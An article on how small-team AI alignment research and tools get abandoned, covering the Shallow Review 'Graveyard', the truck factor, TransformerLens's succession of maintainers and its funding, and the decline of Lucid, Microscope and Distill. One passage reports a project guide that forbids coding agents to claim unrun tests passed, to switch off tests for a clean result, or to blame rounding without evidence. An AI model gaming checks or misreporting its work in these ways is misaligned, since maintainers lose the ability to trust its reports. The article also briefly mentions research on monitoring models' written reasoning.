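# Abandoned findings and unmaintained code in small-team AI alignment research

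## What it means for alignment research to be abandoned

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even as the systems grow more capable. The large AI companies employ many of the people who work on it, and many others work in university labs, in nonprofits with a handful of staff, or alone on a grant. These small teams have produced well-known findings and software that researchers elsewhere rely on, but they have also left behind findings that nobody follows up and code that nobody repairs.

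"Small" here means about ten people or fewer, often one or two. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), one edition of an annual catalogue of the field, gives rough headcounts for each research agenda, meaning a line of work with a stated aim that spans several papers and often several people. It estimates that the companies' own teams have over 1,000 full-time workers tuning models' outputs. Simplex, which applies a theory of prediction called computational mechanics to neural networks, has an estimated one to ten, with two people named and $74,000 in publicly announced funding. Alex Altair, who runs a small theory group, commented under the catalogue that his group had averaged two people over the year. The next edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), gives a headcount of three for the learning-theoretic agenda, an attempt at a mathematical theory of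 intelligent agents.

### How small teams work, and where responsibility lapses

A typical project begins with a mentoring programme or a grant. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, pairs newcomers with established researchers for a few months. Grant-makers such as the Long-Term Future Fund pay stipends that cover one person's living costs, usually for a few months to a year. Towards the end of the project, the researcher writes up the result as a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites where much of the field publishes, and sometimes as a conference paper too. The researcher puts the code in a public repository on a site such as GitHub.

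Responsibility for a project usually lapses once the work is public and the money has run out. Until then, the author has good reason to answer questions and the mentor has good reason to check the result. Afterwards, the mentor has a new group of newcomers, and the author is writing the next application or has taken a job on something else. The funder agreed to pay for a period of work, not to maintain the results. Often nobody decides to stop. The post and repository stay online, and a visitor can tell whether the project is still active only by the date of the last change and the number of unanswered questions.

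Abandonment affects code sooner than findings. A research library depends on other software, which keeps changing, and on particular AI models, which developers replace every few months. A repository that nobody updates can therefore stop running within a year or two. Software is "unmaintained" when it is still public but has no maintainer, the person who reviews changes, fixes faults and releases new versions. Findings become less certain with each new generation of models, and somebody has to rerun the experiment to find out whether the old result still holds.

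### Orphaned, superseded, refuted, absorbed

A line of work can stop in four ways, only one of which is clearly a waste.

A finding is orphaned when nobody is extending or testing it, though nobody has refuted it or replaced it with something better. One example is the finding from early 2023 that certain "glitch tokens" (fragments of text that a model reads as single units) made GPT-3 models behave strangely. OpenAI later withdrew the models, so outsiders cannot rerun the original experiments.

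Work is superseded when something newer does the same job better. Sparse autoencoders are small networks that represent a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as combinations of a few features that researchers hope to interpret. Within about a year, interpretability researchers replaced the designs they used in 2023 with "gated" and "JumpReLU" versions, both listed in the 2024 review. These reconstruct the activations more accurately for the same number of active features, so few people need to go back to the older designs.

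Refuted work stopped because someone checked it and found it wrong. Contrast-consistent search, a method from 2022, was presented as a way to read from a model's activations which statements the model takes to be true. A year later, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that many features unrelated to truth satisfy the method's training objective equally well.

Absorbed work continues under another name or in another group. In 2023 Anthropic had an agenda called externalised reasoning oversight, which involved making a model reason in plain English and inspecting that reasoning for signs of trouble. The 2024 review listed it among agendas with no public output that year, but the same edition had an active entry on keeping models' written reasoning faithful. By 2025, monitoring such reasoning had its own entry with 17 listed outputs. Someone who looked only for the original agenda's name would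 have wrongly concluded that the work had stopped.

These labels describe a piece of work at a given date, and several can apply to one project at once. Other papers may still use a team's main finding when nobody maintains its code. An orphaned project can also become obsolete if a later method replaces it. Findings that people have stopped citing without saying why are hard to classify, because an outsider would have to rerun the experiment to tell whether people stopped believing the finding or just neglected it.

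### Truck factor

How exposed a project is to this kind of lapse depends partly on how many people understand it. Software engineers have a measure for that, the truck factor: the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a software project in serious trouble. (The name comes from a grim joke about how many of them a truck would have to hit.)

One common way to estimate a project's truck factor starts from its recorded history. Each file is assigned a main author, roughly the person who has written most of it. Developers are then removed one at a time, starting with the main author of the most files, until more than half of the files have lost their main author. The truck factor is the number of people removed.

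Suppose a library has 40 files and three developers, and the first is main author of 26 files, the second of 8 and the third of 6. If the first developer leaves, 26 files (65%) lose their main author. That is over half, so the truck factor is 1. If the other two left instead, only 14 files (35%) would lose theirs, and the library would be fine by this measure.

If the second developer had taken over eight of the first one's files, the split would be 18, 16 and 6. Losing the first developer would then leave 45% of the files without a main author, which is below the threshold. Losing the second as well would raise the total to 34 files and cross it. The truck factor would therefore rise to 2 without the project hiring anyone.

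The measure is crude. It gives a trivial file the same weight as the library's core code, and its halfway threshold is a convention. It also leaves out permissions, so it misses the harm done when the only person who can publish new versions leaves. It tells us little about a repository that one researcher wrote during one stipend, where the value is 1 from the first day. It is most useful for shared libraries, which may have many contributors but few people who could maintain them. Software researchers have also measured how often open-source projects lose their main developers and how often projects survive the loss.

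### The Shallow Reviews and their Graveyard

The annual Shallow Review series, which supplied the headcounts above, appears to be the only regular public record of which research agendas, as opposed to code, have stopped. When the series began in 2023, its compilers complained that the field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that it lacked the shared knowledge of who was doing what, what people had abandoned, and why that would keep it from losing progress. One of them added that the field's active agendas had changed completely in the five years since he entered it.

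For the 2024 edition, the compilers took the previous year's list and moved every agenda without public output that year into a separate section. They put agendas they knew to be inactive in another section, headed "Graveyard". The difference matters because a group with no recent output may only be between papers.

The Graveyard of 2024 lists work that continued elsewhere as well as work that ended. It includes the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in April of that year, and the agent foundations work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with a note that some of its people continue elsewhere. It also includes "Krueger Lab Cambridge", but David Krueger's lab had moved, and the same edition lists it as an active group at Mila, the Montreal AI institute.

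"Old-school OpenAI" lists fourteen people, among them Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike and John Schulman. It also lists as ended a team, AGI Readiness, and a name, "OpenAI Superalignment Team". A reader challenged that last wording in the comments. He said that, according to press coverage, OpenAI had dissolved the whole team and its leaders had left, and that he had seen no new work towards its goal of a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. The reply was that OpenAI's Alignment Science group was continuing relevant work and that other parts of the community were still pursuing the agenda. The reader accepted the point about the wider community. Even though the team was famous and widely covered in the press, two informed people needed several messages to settle what had ended.

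The remaining entry, and the one most like the small-team cases, is the work of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague on how language models interact with one another. In 2023 the compilers had credited it with four people and about $300,000. The 2025 edition names the group and its leader, Jan Kulveit, under several agendas on systems of many AIs, so the work did not end because its people had given up on the subject. It is harder to say what became of the particular experiments, since the Graveyard entry is a single line that gives no reason. None of these 2024 entries is a single finding or a piece of software.

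The 2025 edition covers 30 November 2024 to 30 November 2025. It sorts the field into about 70 agendas and has about 800 links, up from about 300 the year before and 200 in 2023. The compilers used software to gather over 3,000 candidate links, filtered them loosely with a language model, and reviewed the rest by hand. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, they did not rely on silence alone to judge whether work had stopped, but contacted people from most of the agendas that seemed silent or inactive, in case the review had missed something.

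Its Graveyard nonetheless has little to do with small teams. One entry is half of FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, including its work on JEPA, a design in which a model learns to predict abstract representations of missing data. Another is "Science of Evals", the effort to make the testing of AI models more scientific, and this entry refers to work that may continue it. Three other organisations are listed separately as active but without public technical output.

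Part of the reason may be how the compilers now categorize the work. They describe the 2025 agendas as less "charisma-based" and more about types of solution. Some entries in 2023 were a single researcher's project, so the entry ended if that researcher left. The entry for "reverse engineering" neural networks covers 33 outputs from many groups, so it can look the same after one person leaves. The newer arrangement probably describes the field better, but it makes individual dead ends harder to see.

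Single findings have always been hard to see in these reviews. The 2024 review describes the discovery of oddities such as glitch tokens as "not an agenda, an input", and its compilers say they exclude exploratory research, meaning anything without a manifesto. An abandoned finding of this kind therefore has no entry to move to the Graveyard.

The compilers also worked quickly, as the title indicates, spending about one hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025, and they used only public information. In 2024 they left out Steven Byrnes's research on the brain's social instincts, which had an entry in 2023, although he was still working on it. They restored the entry after he commented. A commenter from the company AE Studio pointed out that three papers listed in the 2025 edition had correct links but nonexistent titles, and that one listed critique did not exist. He suspected that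 a language model had invented them. The wrong titles are a reason to check an entry before relying on it, though they do not show that the judgements about which agendas are inactive are also wrong.

Two omissions limit what readers can learn from the series about why research is abandoned. The 2024 edition gives public funding figures for many entries, but the compilers stopped collecting them in 2025, so readers can no longer compare an agenda's funding with what happened to it. The compilers also cover papers and blog posts but not code repositories, so a library that hundreds of researchers use could lose its last maintainer without any change to the list. Someone would have to read the repository's history to find out.

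## TransformerLens: a library passed from one maintainer to the next

TransformerLens is a Python library for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by examining its internals. Hundreds of other repositories depend on it, but it has had only one or two maintainers at a time, and four in total since 2022. It came close to neglect at least once but is still in active development.

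### What the library does

A language model splits text into tokens, turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them. Standard software for running a model returns its scores for the next token and, by default, few of the numbers computed in between. TransformerLens names each intermediate step and can save a copy of the numbers there.

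When a researcher runs GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, on the words "The quick brown fox", for example, the library returns a cache of activations along with the scores. The researcher can look up `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` for the numbers that enter the first layer, or `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` for that layer's attention pattern, which is how heavily each token draws on the tokens before it.

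The researcher can also change the numbers while the model runs by using a hook, a function that the library calls at one of the named points. The hook can replace the numbers there, and the rest of the model then uses the new ones. For example, a researcher who thinks that one part of the fifth layer helps GPT-2 complete a name can set that part's output to zero and see whether the model still completes the name.

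Neel Nanda wrote the first version of TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and starting independent research. In the README, he explains that he was frustrated by how few open-source tools there were for looking inside models, though there were plenty for using and training them. He took much of the interface from Garcon, a tool that Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah had built at Anthropic. He wanted people outside the big companies to be able to study a small model in an online notebook.

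The README lists eight pieces of research done with the library, including *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2023 spotlight paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The project chose the list itself and included nothing later than 2023, so it greatly understates the library's use. Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali gave a better figure in a comment on *TransformerLens Bridge Funding* (2025), a fundraising appeal on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects. He wrote that over 500 public repositories relied on the package, including code from Meta Research, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. He was urging people to donate, but anyone can check such a count. Callum McDougall added that the library had been invaluable in creating ARENA, a course that trains engineers for alignment research.

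TransformerLens had about 19,350 downloads a week in May 2026, according to depscope's tracking page, *transformer-lens*. That overstates the number of people, since automated tests often reinstall a package every time they run.

### Four maintainers

Joseph Bloom took over the library next. On his Manifund profile, he called himself one of its two current maintainers. He had raised $51,400 on the site for research on how models trained on recorded game play represent their goals. His progress reports to donors cover that research and don't mention maintaining TransformerLens. Partway through the grant, he moved to sparse autoencoders with his donors' agreement and wrote his own library for training them.

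At the end of March 2024, Bloom asked Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with nearly fifteen years' experience, if he wanted to become primary maintainer. Neither man's public account links the handover to Bloom's change of subject. Meyer started part-time in April. In *TransformerLens 2.0*, the announcement of his first major release, he writes that many pull requests (changes outsiders had offered to the project) had been waiting a long time for a reply, and that many reported problems had not been dealt with. New versions had kept coming out, but by the time Meyer arrived the library was partway to being unmaintained.

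In his first month, Meyer and the contributors answered every waiting pull request and merged about 30, from around 20 people. He also talked to about a dozen users. Clearing the backlog evidently took working hours more than research skill. Meyer wrote that he was not a researcher and was approaching the job purely as an engineer.

The third handover was more gradual. Jonah Larson, an engineer with a decade of experience in business software, had worked with Meyer in a previous job, and Meyer introduced him to TransformerLens. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) writes that he followed Meyer's work from summer 2025, began contributing that autumn and became primary maintainer in February 2026, "with Bryce needing to take a step back". He gives no further reason. Meyer kept advising him while he finished the release, and the June 2026 README lists both as maintainers.

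Bloom found Meyer in conversation, and Meyer brought in a former colleague, Larson. No funder ran a search for either successor. This worked twice, but it depended on the outgoing maintainer knowing a suitable person and asking them. Larson had contributed for some months before he took charge, whereas Meyer took over within days of talking to Bloom.

Outsiders would have had trouble following these changes of maintainer. A copy of the README that ecosyste.ms collected in June 2024, about two months after Meyer took over, still lists Joseph Bloom as maintainer. The June 2026 version lists Meyer and Larson in its opening lines but only Meyer under "Credits".

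### Why each new model cost so much work

Meyer and Larson both inherited a design that made the library harder to maintain with every new AI model. Researchers get most open models from Hugging Face, a company that hosts them and publishes `transformers`, the standard software for running them. Model families like Llama, Mistral and Gemma share a general plan but differ in details, such as how they encode a token's position or rescale numbers between layers.

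Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens ran a single transformer implementation of their own, HookedTransformer, instead of Hugging Face's code, and every model family had to fit into it. This let a researcher write an analysis once and run it on any supported model, because the named points were the same in all of them.

To add a model family, a contributor first had to find out how the new models' calculations differed from those the library could already do, then extend the shared implementation to cover the differences. Next, the contributor had to write code to rename and reshape the published weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to fit the library's layout. Finally, the contributor had to check that the library's logits, the raw scores a model gives each candidate for the next token, matched Hugging Face's. Somebody then had to keep them matching as the shared code changed.

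Safety, a firm that scans Python packages for security flaws, has collected release notes in *Transformer-lens* that give an idea of the pace of changes. In version 1.15.0, one contributor added the Phi and Gemma models in separate changes, and another added Qwen 1.5. Two versions earlier, different people had added CodeLlama, Mistral and the larger Bloom models. A maintainer had to review each change.

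Any small difference between a model in TransformerLens and the original was also a possible bug. According to the notes that Safety reproduces, version 2.9.0 brought "a number of models" closer to their behaviour in `transformers`. One fix was for Bloom models that produced strange output when a common speed-up was switched on. Such faults are serious in interpretability because a researcher may spend weeks explaining a behaviour that the original model doesn't have.

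Some gaps came from rounding rather than mistakes. Mixtral models send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, or experts. A rounding difference can change which expert is chosen, which then enlarges the difference. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* puts the typical spread of the error in Mixtral's logits at about 0.002 at reduced numerical precision. That changes the odds between two candidate tokens by roughly 0.2%, which is harmless for most purposes, but a study of the routing itself would have to account for it.

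At the time of the 2.0 announcement, Meyer called model support a very hard problem, reported that missing models were among users' most common complaints, and expected the problem to get worse as more models came out. He suggested a general wrapper around Hugging Face models, plug-ins that would let people publish support for a model outside the main project, and an overhaul of how the library configured its models. He thought it very likely that none of these would be the answer. Version 3 has the wrapper and a form of the plug-ins.

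### The 3.0 redesign

Larson released version 3.0 on 17 April 2026. Its main addition, TransformerBridge, loads the original Hugging Face model, leaves its code in place and adds the library's named points around it. Each architecture needs an adapter, a file that records which part of the model corresponds to which standard component. For example, OpenAI's first GPT model stores its token embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens) under `transformer.tokens_embed`, while LG's EXAONE models store theirs under `transformer.wte`. The adapters map both to the same component, so an analysis can use one name for either model.

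The 2.0 release supported roughly two dozen model families, and version 3.0 supports 48 architectures. The number of individual models grew much faster, from about 200 under version 2 to some 9,000, because one adapter covers every model with the same architecture. Nobody has tested all 9,000, but the project publishes a table of the models that have passed its checks. While 3.0 was still in beta and covered almost 5,000 models, Meyer described that coverage as "hypothetical support".

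The new design's adapters refer to parts of Hugging Face's code by name, so changes to that code can break them. According to TransformerLens' *AGENTS.md*, a guide for AI coding agents that work on the repository, every minor release of `transformers` can do this. Repairing an adapter's mapping is normally less work than re-implementing a model, but Hugging Face's releases now determine when repairs are needed.

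For many architectures, the bridge still re-implements the attention step, presumably so that researchers can access its intermediate values. This code assumed that models encode position as Llama does. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 does it differently, and contributors measured logits up to 13.6 away from the correct values before they fixed the fault. An error of 13.6 in one token's logit changes its odds against another token by a factor of about 800,000.

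### What happened to existing code

TransformerLens started out as EasyTransformer, and later changes broke compatibility with code from that period. The library's *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* directs people with such code to a pinned old version. Meyer also found that a project written for version 1.0 might not run on 1.17, and he decided that tracing every difference was not worth the time. From 2.0 on, he adopted semantic versioning, under which developers may remove features only when the first number of the version changes.

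Two small features disappeared outright in 3.0, both of which Meyer had marked for removal two years earlier. Python 3.8 and 3.9 went too, so anyone still on those has to stay with version 2. Most other old code keeps working for now:

| Old code | In version 3 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Loading a model with `HookedTransformer` | Works, with no new architectures | Removal planned for the next major version |
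| Old names for points, such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | Work as aliases of the new names | Possible removal in version 4 |
| Short model names, such as `gpt2` | Work on the bridge, with a warning | Removal planned for the next major version |
| Automatic adjustment of weights on loading | Off in the bridge; one extra command applies it | No removal announced |
| Options to split a model across several processors or load only its first layers | Missing from the bridge at release | Testing on several processors followed in summer 2026 |

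According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the commands for running a model, caching its activations and attaching hooks are unchanged. A notebook that uses only these commands needs a new import, a new loading command and often the extra command for the weights.

When HookedTransformer loaded a model, it altered the weights in ways that left the predictions the same and made the internals easier to analyse. GPT-2, for instance, normalises its internal values before each main step. It subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation to get a vector *x*, then multiplies by a learned scale *g* and adds a learned offset *c*. The next step applies weights *W* and a constant *b*, giving *W*(*gx* + *c*) + *b*. Combining the scale with the weights, *W′* = *Wg*, and the offset with the constant, *b′* = *b* + *Wc*, gives the same result, *W′x* + *b′*. The library did this in advance,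 which it calls folding, so the learned scale and offset no longer complicated the analysis.

It also centred the output logits by subtracting the same amount from every candidate token's logit. This did not change the probabilities, which depend only on the differences between logits.

The bridge leaves the weights as the developer published them, so its logits match Hugging Face's, which is what most new work needs. But direct logit attribution, a common older technique that divides a predicted token's score among the parts of the model that contributed to it, relies on the altered weights. If a researcher moves such an analysis to the bridge and skips the extra command, the code can still run, but the attributions will be wrong, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*. This is more dangerous than an error message because the researcher may not notice that anything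 has changed.

HookedTransformer is already getting less maintenance. According to a notice in TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, it will be removed in the next major version, although Larson said in April that he intended to remove it and would tell users when the decision was official. In the meantime the old code is in "maintenance mode", and changes to it can go in without the project's acceptance tests, which check the whole system from end to end. The 2023 research in the README's list used this code or its predecessors. Anyone who wants to rerun one of those studies would do best to install the version it used.

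### What the grants paid for

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Meyer $90,000 to work for a year as primary maintainer, a job that included making large changes to the code. The grant is dated April 2024 in *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens*, an entry in Longterm Wiki's independent database of grants. The same entry lists $30,000 in bridge funding for him in July 2025.

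The stipend comes to $7,500 a month. At that rate, the bridge grant would have paid for four months, and the two together for sixteen.

The bridge money lasted longer than that only because the monthly rate was lower. In his Manifund appeal, Meyer requested $10,000 for two months of his time, or $5,000 a month, and $3,000 for Fabian, a contributor he was mentoring. The full $30,000 was to keep Meyer on the project for the rest of 2025, about six months. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, paid for the first two months himself. He noted that he had created the library and that some of his projects would benefit from the work, though he would gain nothing financially. Meyer later reported that full-time development "has been funded through the end of the year", presumably 2025.

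Larson wrote that the project had been working towards 3.0 for more than a year, so the work must have started by spring 2025. If the stipend began in April 2024, it ended at about that time, after a year in which Meyer was also clearing the backlog and publishing the version 2 releases. The bridge grant would then have had to fund most of the work on 3.0. It would cover either four months at the stipend's rate, which is less than a third of the time 3.0 took, or six months at the lower rate, which is less than half.

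On the same assumption, neither grant covered April to June 2025 or the three and a half months before the April 2026 release. These gaps are estimates from grant totals and approximate dates, and they are not evidence of why anyone stepped back. Other income may have filled them, and the stipend may have started later than the database suggests.

The calculation above excludes one other entry in the database, Longterm Wiki's *6-month salary to build & enhance open-source mechanistic interpretability tooling*, which lists a $50,000 grant to Meyer in April 2023. Meyer wrote in spring 2024 that he had become more involved in AI safety only within the previous nine months, so either the date is wrong or the entry omits part of the grant's history.

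EA Funds has closed the Long-Term Future Fund, which funded the stipend, and replaced it with the *Transformative AI Fund*. The new fund typically gives between $10,000 and $150,000, so a stipend of Meyer's size would fit, but it describes its purpose as early-stage support for new projects, including those at existing organisations. A maintainer could probably present a redesign like 3.0 as a new project. It would be harder to do that with a year of answering questions and reviewing other people's changes.

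### Drafting adapters with Claude

In the April announcement, Larson wrote that he was building a tool that would use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft adapters. A contributor would give it the name of an architecture on Hugging Face and get back a draft to finish by hand. He hoped to eventually automate the whole job.

By September 2026, contributors had a working version. The guide for coding agents describes a command, `/add-model-support`, for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Before an adapter counts as done, it needs entries in four places in the code, a test that its logits match Hugging Face's, and a run of the project's verification program. The guide also forbids agents to claim that tests passed without running them, switch off a test to get a clean result, or attribute a numerical difference to rounding without evidence.

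TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models*, a mirror of the repository from early September, shows how much this has sped up the work. One change, titled "Architecture Gaps Fable Sweep", contains more than 30 new adapters and credits Claude Fable 5 as co-author of each. The title suggests that the model worked through the project's list of gaps, which TransformerLens' *HuggingFace Model Scraper* describes as a file of unsupported architectures in order of relevance. The 48 architectures of April are not a fair comparison for speed, because many of the new adapters are small variations on existing ones and the groundwork already existed. Even so, under the old design each of these families would have needed its own work inside HookedTransformer.

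The sweep also uncovered old bugs, including the ERNIE error. Another had left parts of the bridge stuck in training mode. As a result, models with dropout, a training technique that randomly ignores some activations, could give different answers to the same input. This went unnoticed until a small test model with dropout switched on exposed it.

The contributors tested the large models less thoroughly. For several architectures, they checked the adapter on a tiny version with random weights and listed the full-size models as awaiting checks on bigger hardware. Meyer had suggested testing with tiny models in 2024 and admitted that it would be less accurate than testing the real model. These tests can show that the parts connect correctly, but researchers should still compare the full-size model's outputs with Hugging Face's before studying it.

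Reviewing code still needs a person. One recent contribution, written with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.6, was meant to load saved files from another research tool, but its first version expected the wrong field names and would have rejected genuine files. After Larson's review, the contributor corrected the code and replaced a test that used the same wrong format. Every adapter an agent drafts adds to the reviewing, and as far as the public record shows, Larson does most of it.

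The project has found one way to reduce its maintainer's workload. TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration* describes how anyone can write an adapter in a separate package and use it without changing the library. A researcher who needs a new model can publish support for it without waiting for a maintainer's approval.

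## Lucid, Microscope and other interpretability tools

TransformerLens has had a new maintainer each time it needed one, but Lucid, an earlier library for looking inside image models, did not. Chris Olah and his colleagues wrote Lucid at Google, and some of them later used it at OpenAI to build Microscope, a website of ready-made pictures of neurons. They published much of their research in Distill, an online journal that Olah helped to found. Distill stopped publishing in 2021 and Lucid doesn't run on current software, but members of the group went on to study how language models work inside, and other people built new tools for that work.

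### Feature visualisation

An image model such as Google's GoogLeNet can recognise a thousand kinds of object, but nobody can tell from a glance at its weights what any one neuron contributes. Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert tackled this in *Feature Visualization* (2017) by generating a picture that a chosen neuron responds to as strongly as possible. The basic procedure has five steps:

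1. Choose a neuron, or a channel (a set of neurons that look for the same pattern in different parts of the image).
2. Make an image *x* of random noise, run it through the network and record the neuron's activation, *a*(*x*).
3. Calculate the gradient ∂*a*/∂*x*, which gives, for each pixel, how much the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter.
4. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the activation. The new image is *x* + *η* ∂*a*/∂*x*, where *η* sets the size of the step.
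5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several hundred times.

This procedure keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the image, whereas training changes the weights to suit the images. Without further constraints, it tends to produce an image like television static, which excites the neuron but means nothing to a person. The usual remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. The procedure then has to raise the average of *a*(*t*(*x*)) over many small distortions *t*, so patterns that depend on the exact position of single pixels no longer help.

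The core of the method is small enough for one person to rewrite. A user of the fast.ai forum did so in PyTorch instead of TensorFlow, which Lucid used, with random shifts as the only remedy. *Feature visualization in the style of Tensorflow Lucid* reports some early success.

Researchers could use such pictures to make claims about how neurons work together. OpenAI gave the example of a researcher who supposes that GoogLeNet builds a car detector in layer 4c from a wheel detector and a window detector in the previous layer. To check this, other people need to see what all three neurons respond to and how strongly they are connected. Olah's group called a connected set of neurons like this a circuit.

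Feature visualisations can mislead, however. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary patterns unrelated to how the networks handled ordinary photographs. That shows only that deception is possible, but they also found, more worryingly, that unaltered networks process the generated images very differently from natural ones. They also proved that the method can reliably explain only a very small class of functions. Olah's group had other evidence for its circuits, including real photographs and the weights between neurons, so the circuits don't depend on the visualisations alone. But a revived version of Lucid would still rely on a method with these faults.

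### Lucid and the end of TensorFlow 1

Google released Lucid in early 2018. It grew out of DeepDream, an earlier Google program popular for its hallucinatory pictures. According to Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a reader could reproduce the visualisations in the accompanying article by opening a notebook and clicking a button, without installing anything. The notebooks ran in Colab, Google's free service for running code in a browser.

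Lucid's developers wrote it for version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework. Version 2 came out in 2019 and changed how programs run their calculations, and nobody converted Lucid to it. Lucid still worked in Colab because a one-line command switched a notebook back to version 1, but Google removed that option in August 2022. Users swapped advice in *How to run old version tensorflow notebook on Google colab*, where one suggestion was to install TensorFlow 1.15 by hand. That version needs Python 3.7 or older, which Colab no longer uses. The change therefore broke Lucid for people who had relied on Colab to avoid setting anything up themselves.

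Lucid's repository last changed in February 2023, according to ecosyste.ms. Its owner has since archived it, making it read-only, so its 85 open issues will stay open. Lucid had about 4,700 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 656 forks (copies made by other users), but nobody took over its maintenance.

Neither Google nor OpenAI converted Lucid to TensorFlow 2, though both backed it. Google controlled the repository, which belonged to TensorFlow's GitHub account, but the people who knew the code best worked at OpenAI. Chris Olah had moved there, and by 2020 OpenAI was helping to maintain the library. The companies may have skipped the conversion because it would have taken a lot of work and many researchers were switching to PyTorch anyway.

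Outsiders converted Lucid to PyTorch instead. According to Lucent's documentation, Lim Swee Kiat wrote the adaptation, named Lucent, and Tom Lieberum documented it and developed it further. The documentation describes the project as under active development, but piwheels lists nine releases of *torch-lucent*, the first in May 2020 and the last on 1 May 2021.

Lucent later had a milder version of Lucid's problem. The owner of one fork writes that the original "seems to be abandoned" and no longer works with Colab's default libraries, probably because of newer versions of PyTorch and of kornia, an image-processing library. The owner hopes to repair it and make it simple enough to teach with. ecosyste.ms shows a change to the original repository in March 2025, with 21 issues open and the project not archived, so "abandoned" may be too strong. However, the published package still contains code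 from 2021.

### OpenAI Microscope

In April 2020 OpenAI launched Microscope, an online collection of Lucid visualisations of every neuron in the important layers of eight or nine well-known image models (the announcement gives both numbers). OpenAI gave three reasons for making it. Looking up a neuron took seconds, while generating its picture took minutes. Each neuron also had its own link, so a reader of a paper could see exactly which neuron in which version of GoogLeNet the writer meant. And visualising a whole network could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, which many researchers couldn't afford.

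The small team expected to add models and techniques within months. OpenAI credited Schubert, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter as the main contributors, and also credited Nick Cammarata, Gabriel Goh and Olah. Even the first set of models had been difficult because each had its own quirks. The Next Web (2020) quoted OpenAI as saying that getting everything to work smoothly was harder than one would expect.

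It is uncertain whether Microscope is still online. Its pictures already exist, so the site can keep working without Lucid, the library that made them, for as long as OpenAI pays to host it. Once the hosting stops, every link from a paper to a neuron will break. Replacing the pictures would then take a lot of computing time and either a working copy of Lucid or a repaired Lucent.

### Why Distill stopped

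Distill began informally in 2016 and launched as a journal the next year. Its articles had interactive diagrams, and some linked to notebooks where readers could reproduce a diagram and then change the experiment. The editors conducted peer review publicly on GitHub. In its first progress review, Distill (2018) reported over a million readers for only 12 papers, which had been cited an average of 23 times each. The editors estimated that this would put Distill in the top 2% of journals, though they admitted that a high average is easier with so few papers. More than 6,000 readers had opened the notebooks, about 3% of those who saw an article that linked to one.

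Most researchers lacked the design skills for this kind of article, so the editors taught them, which could take 20 to 80 hours per article. The editors were volunteers with research jobs and had already become "severely over-capacity". An editor who had coached an author for weeks then had to decide whether to accept the article. Many potential authors were friends or colleagues of the editors, so the editors repeatedly had to go to the steering committee to find someone independent.

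In 2018, Distill's editors responded by recruiting and by cutting back on coaching. They wrote that a larger team would make the journal more robust, and started by taking on Arvind Satyanarayan, a specialist in data visualisation. They insisted that any new editor share Distill's unusual values, which limited the choice. So they knew three years before the journal stopped that it relied on too few people.

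On 2 July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year break that the editors might extend indefinitely. Olah, Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the notice, writing that running Distill as a journal created "structural friction" and that "these frictions have caused our team to struggle with burnout."

The editors used "friction" to mean that the journal's rules worked against their most useful work. An editor who spent 50 hours mentoring someone through an article had arguably earned authorship, but an author could hardly judge the article impartially. The editors were also among the few people able and willing to write such articles, but when they published their own, critics accused them of using the journal to promote themselves. They therefore left several of their articles unpublished, although they thought readers would have valued them.

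They blamed the burnout partly on these conflicting roles, because it had affected several volunteers. They also blamed their own standards, which left them constantly feeling that they were falling short.

The editors had also lost faith in the journal's purpose. They had founded it on the theory that if a journal published interactive explanations, universities would give researchers credit for making them. After four years they concluded that open-minded institutions took good work seriously wherever it appeared, and that conservative ones were not persuaded by the journal. They thought authors were held back by the effort and the rare mix of scientific and design skill that the articles needed. They expected most such work to move to one-off websites, and pointed to David Ha, who had published articles this way with Distill's free template.

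Distill's editors considered handing the journal over but decided against it, because much of its value lay in showing a "weird and idiosyncratic vision" that they wanted to preserve. They also argued that running Distill slowly and without energy would waste authors' time and might discourage someone else from starting a better journal. They chose to stop and explained why, whereas Lucid stopped getting attention. Short grants played no part in the editors' decision. Money could have paid for editing hours, but paid editors would still have had to coach authors and then judge them.

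In late 2026, Distill's "About" page, *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, still described the journal's break as indefinite, below an offer of $10,000 prizes. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, an essay for the Topos Institute, Oderinwale (2025) writes that nobody has started a replacement. She notes that each article needed a visualisation expert, a web developer and a subject specialist, and thinks the team did too little to make its methods easy to copy. Her proposals include reusable diagrams, volunteer contributions as on Wikipedia, and grants for explanatory work. The first two would reduce the hours each article takes but wouldn't settle whether researchers get credit for the work, which she also considers a problem.

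### From image models to language models

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), one of the last papers that the OpenAI group published in Distill, was already partly about language. It examined CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, and described neurons that respond to the same idea in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. Its eight authors include all six people whom OpenAI had credited with Microscope.

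Olah then left for Anthropic, where his team published its language model research on its own website, Transformer Circuits, in articles that look a lot like Distill's.

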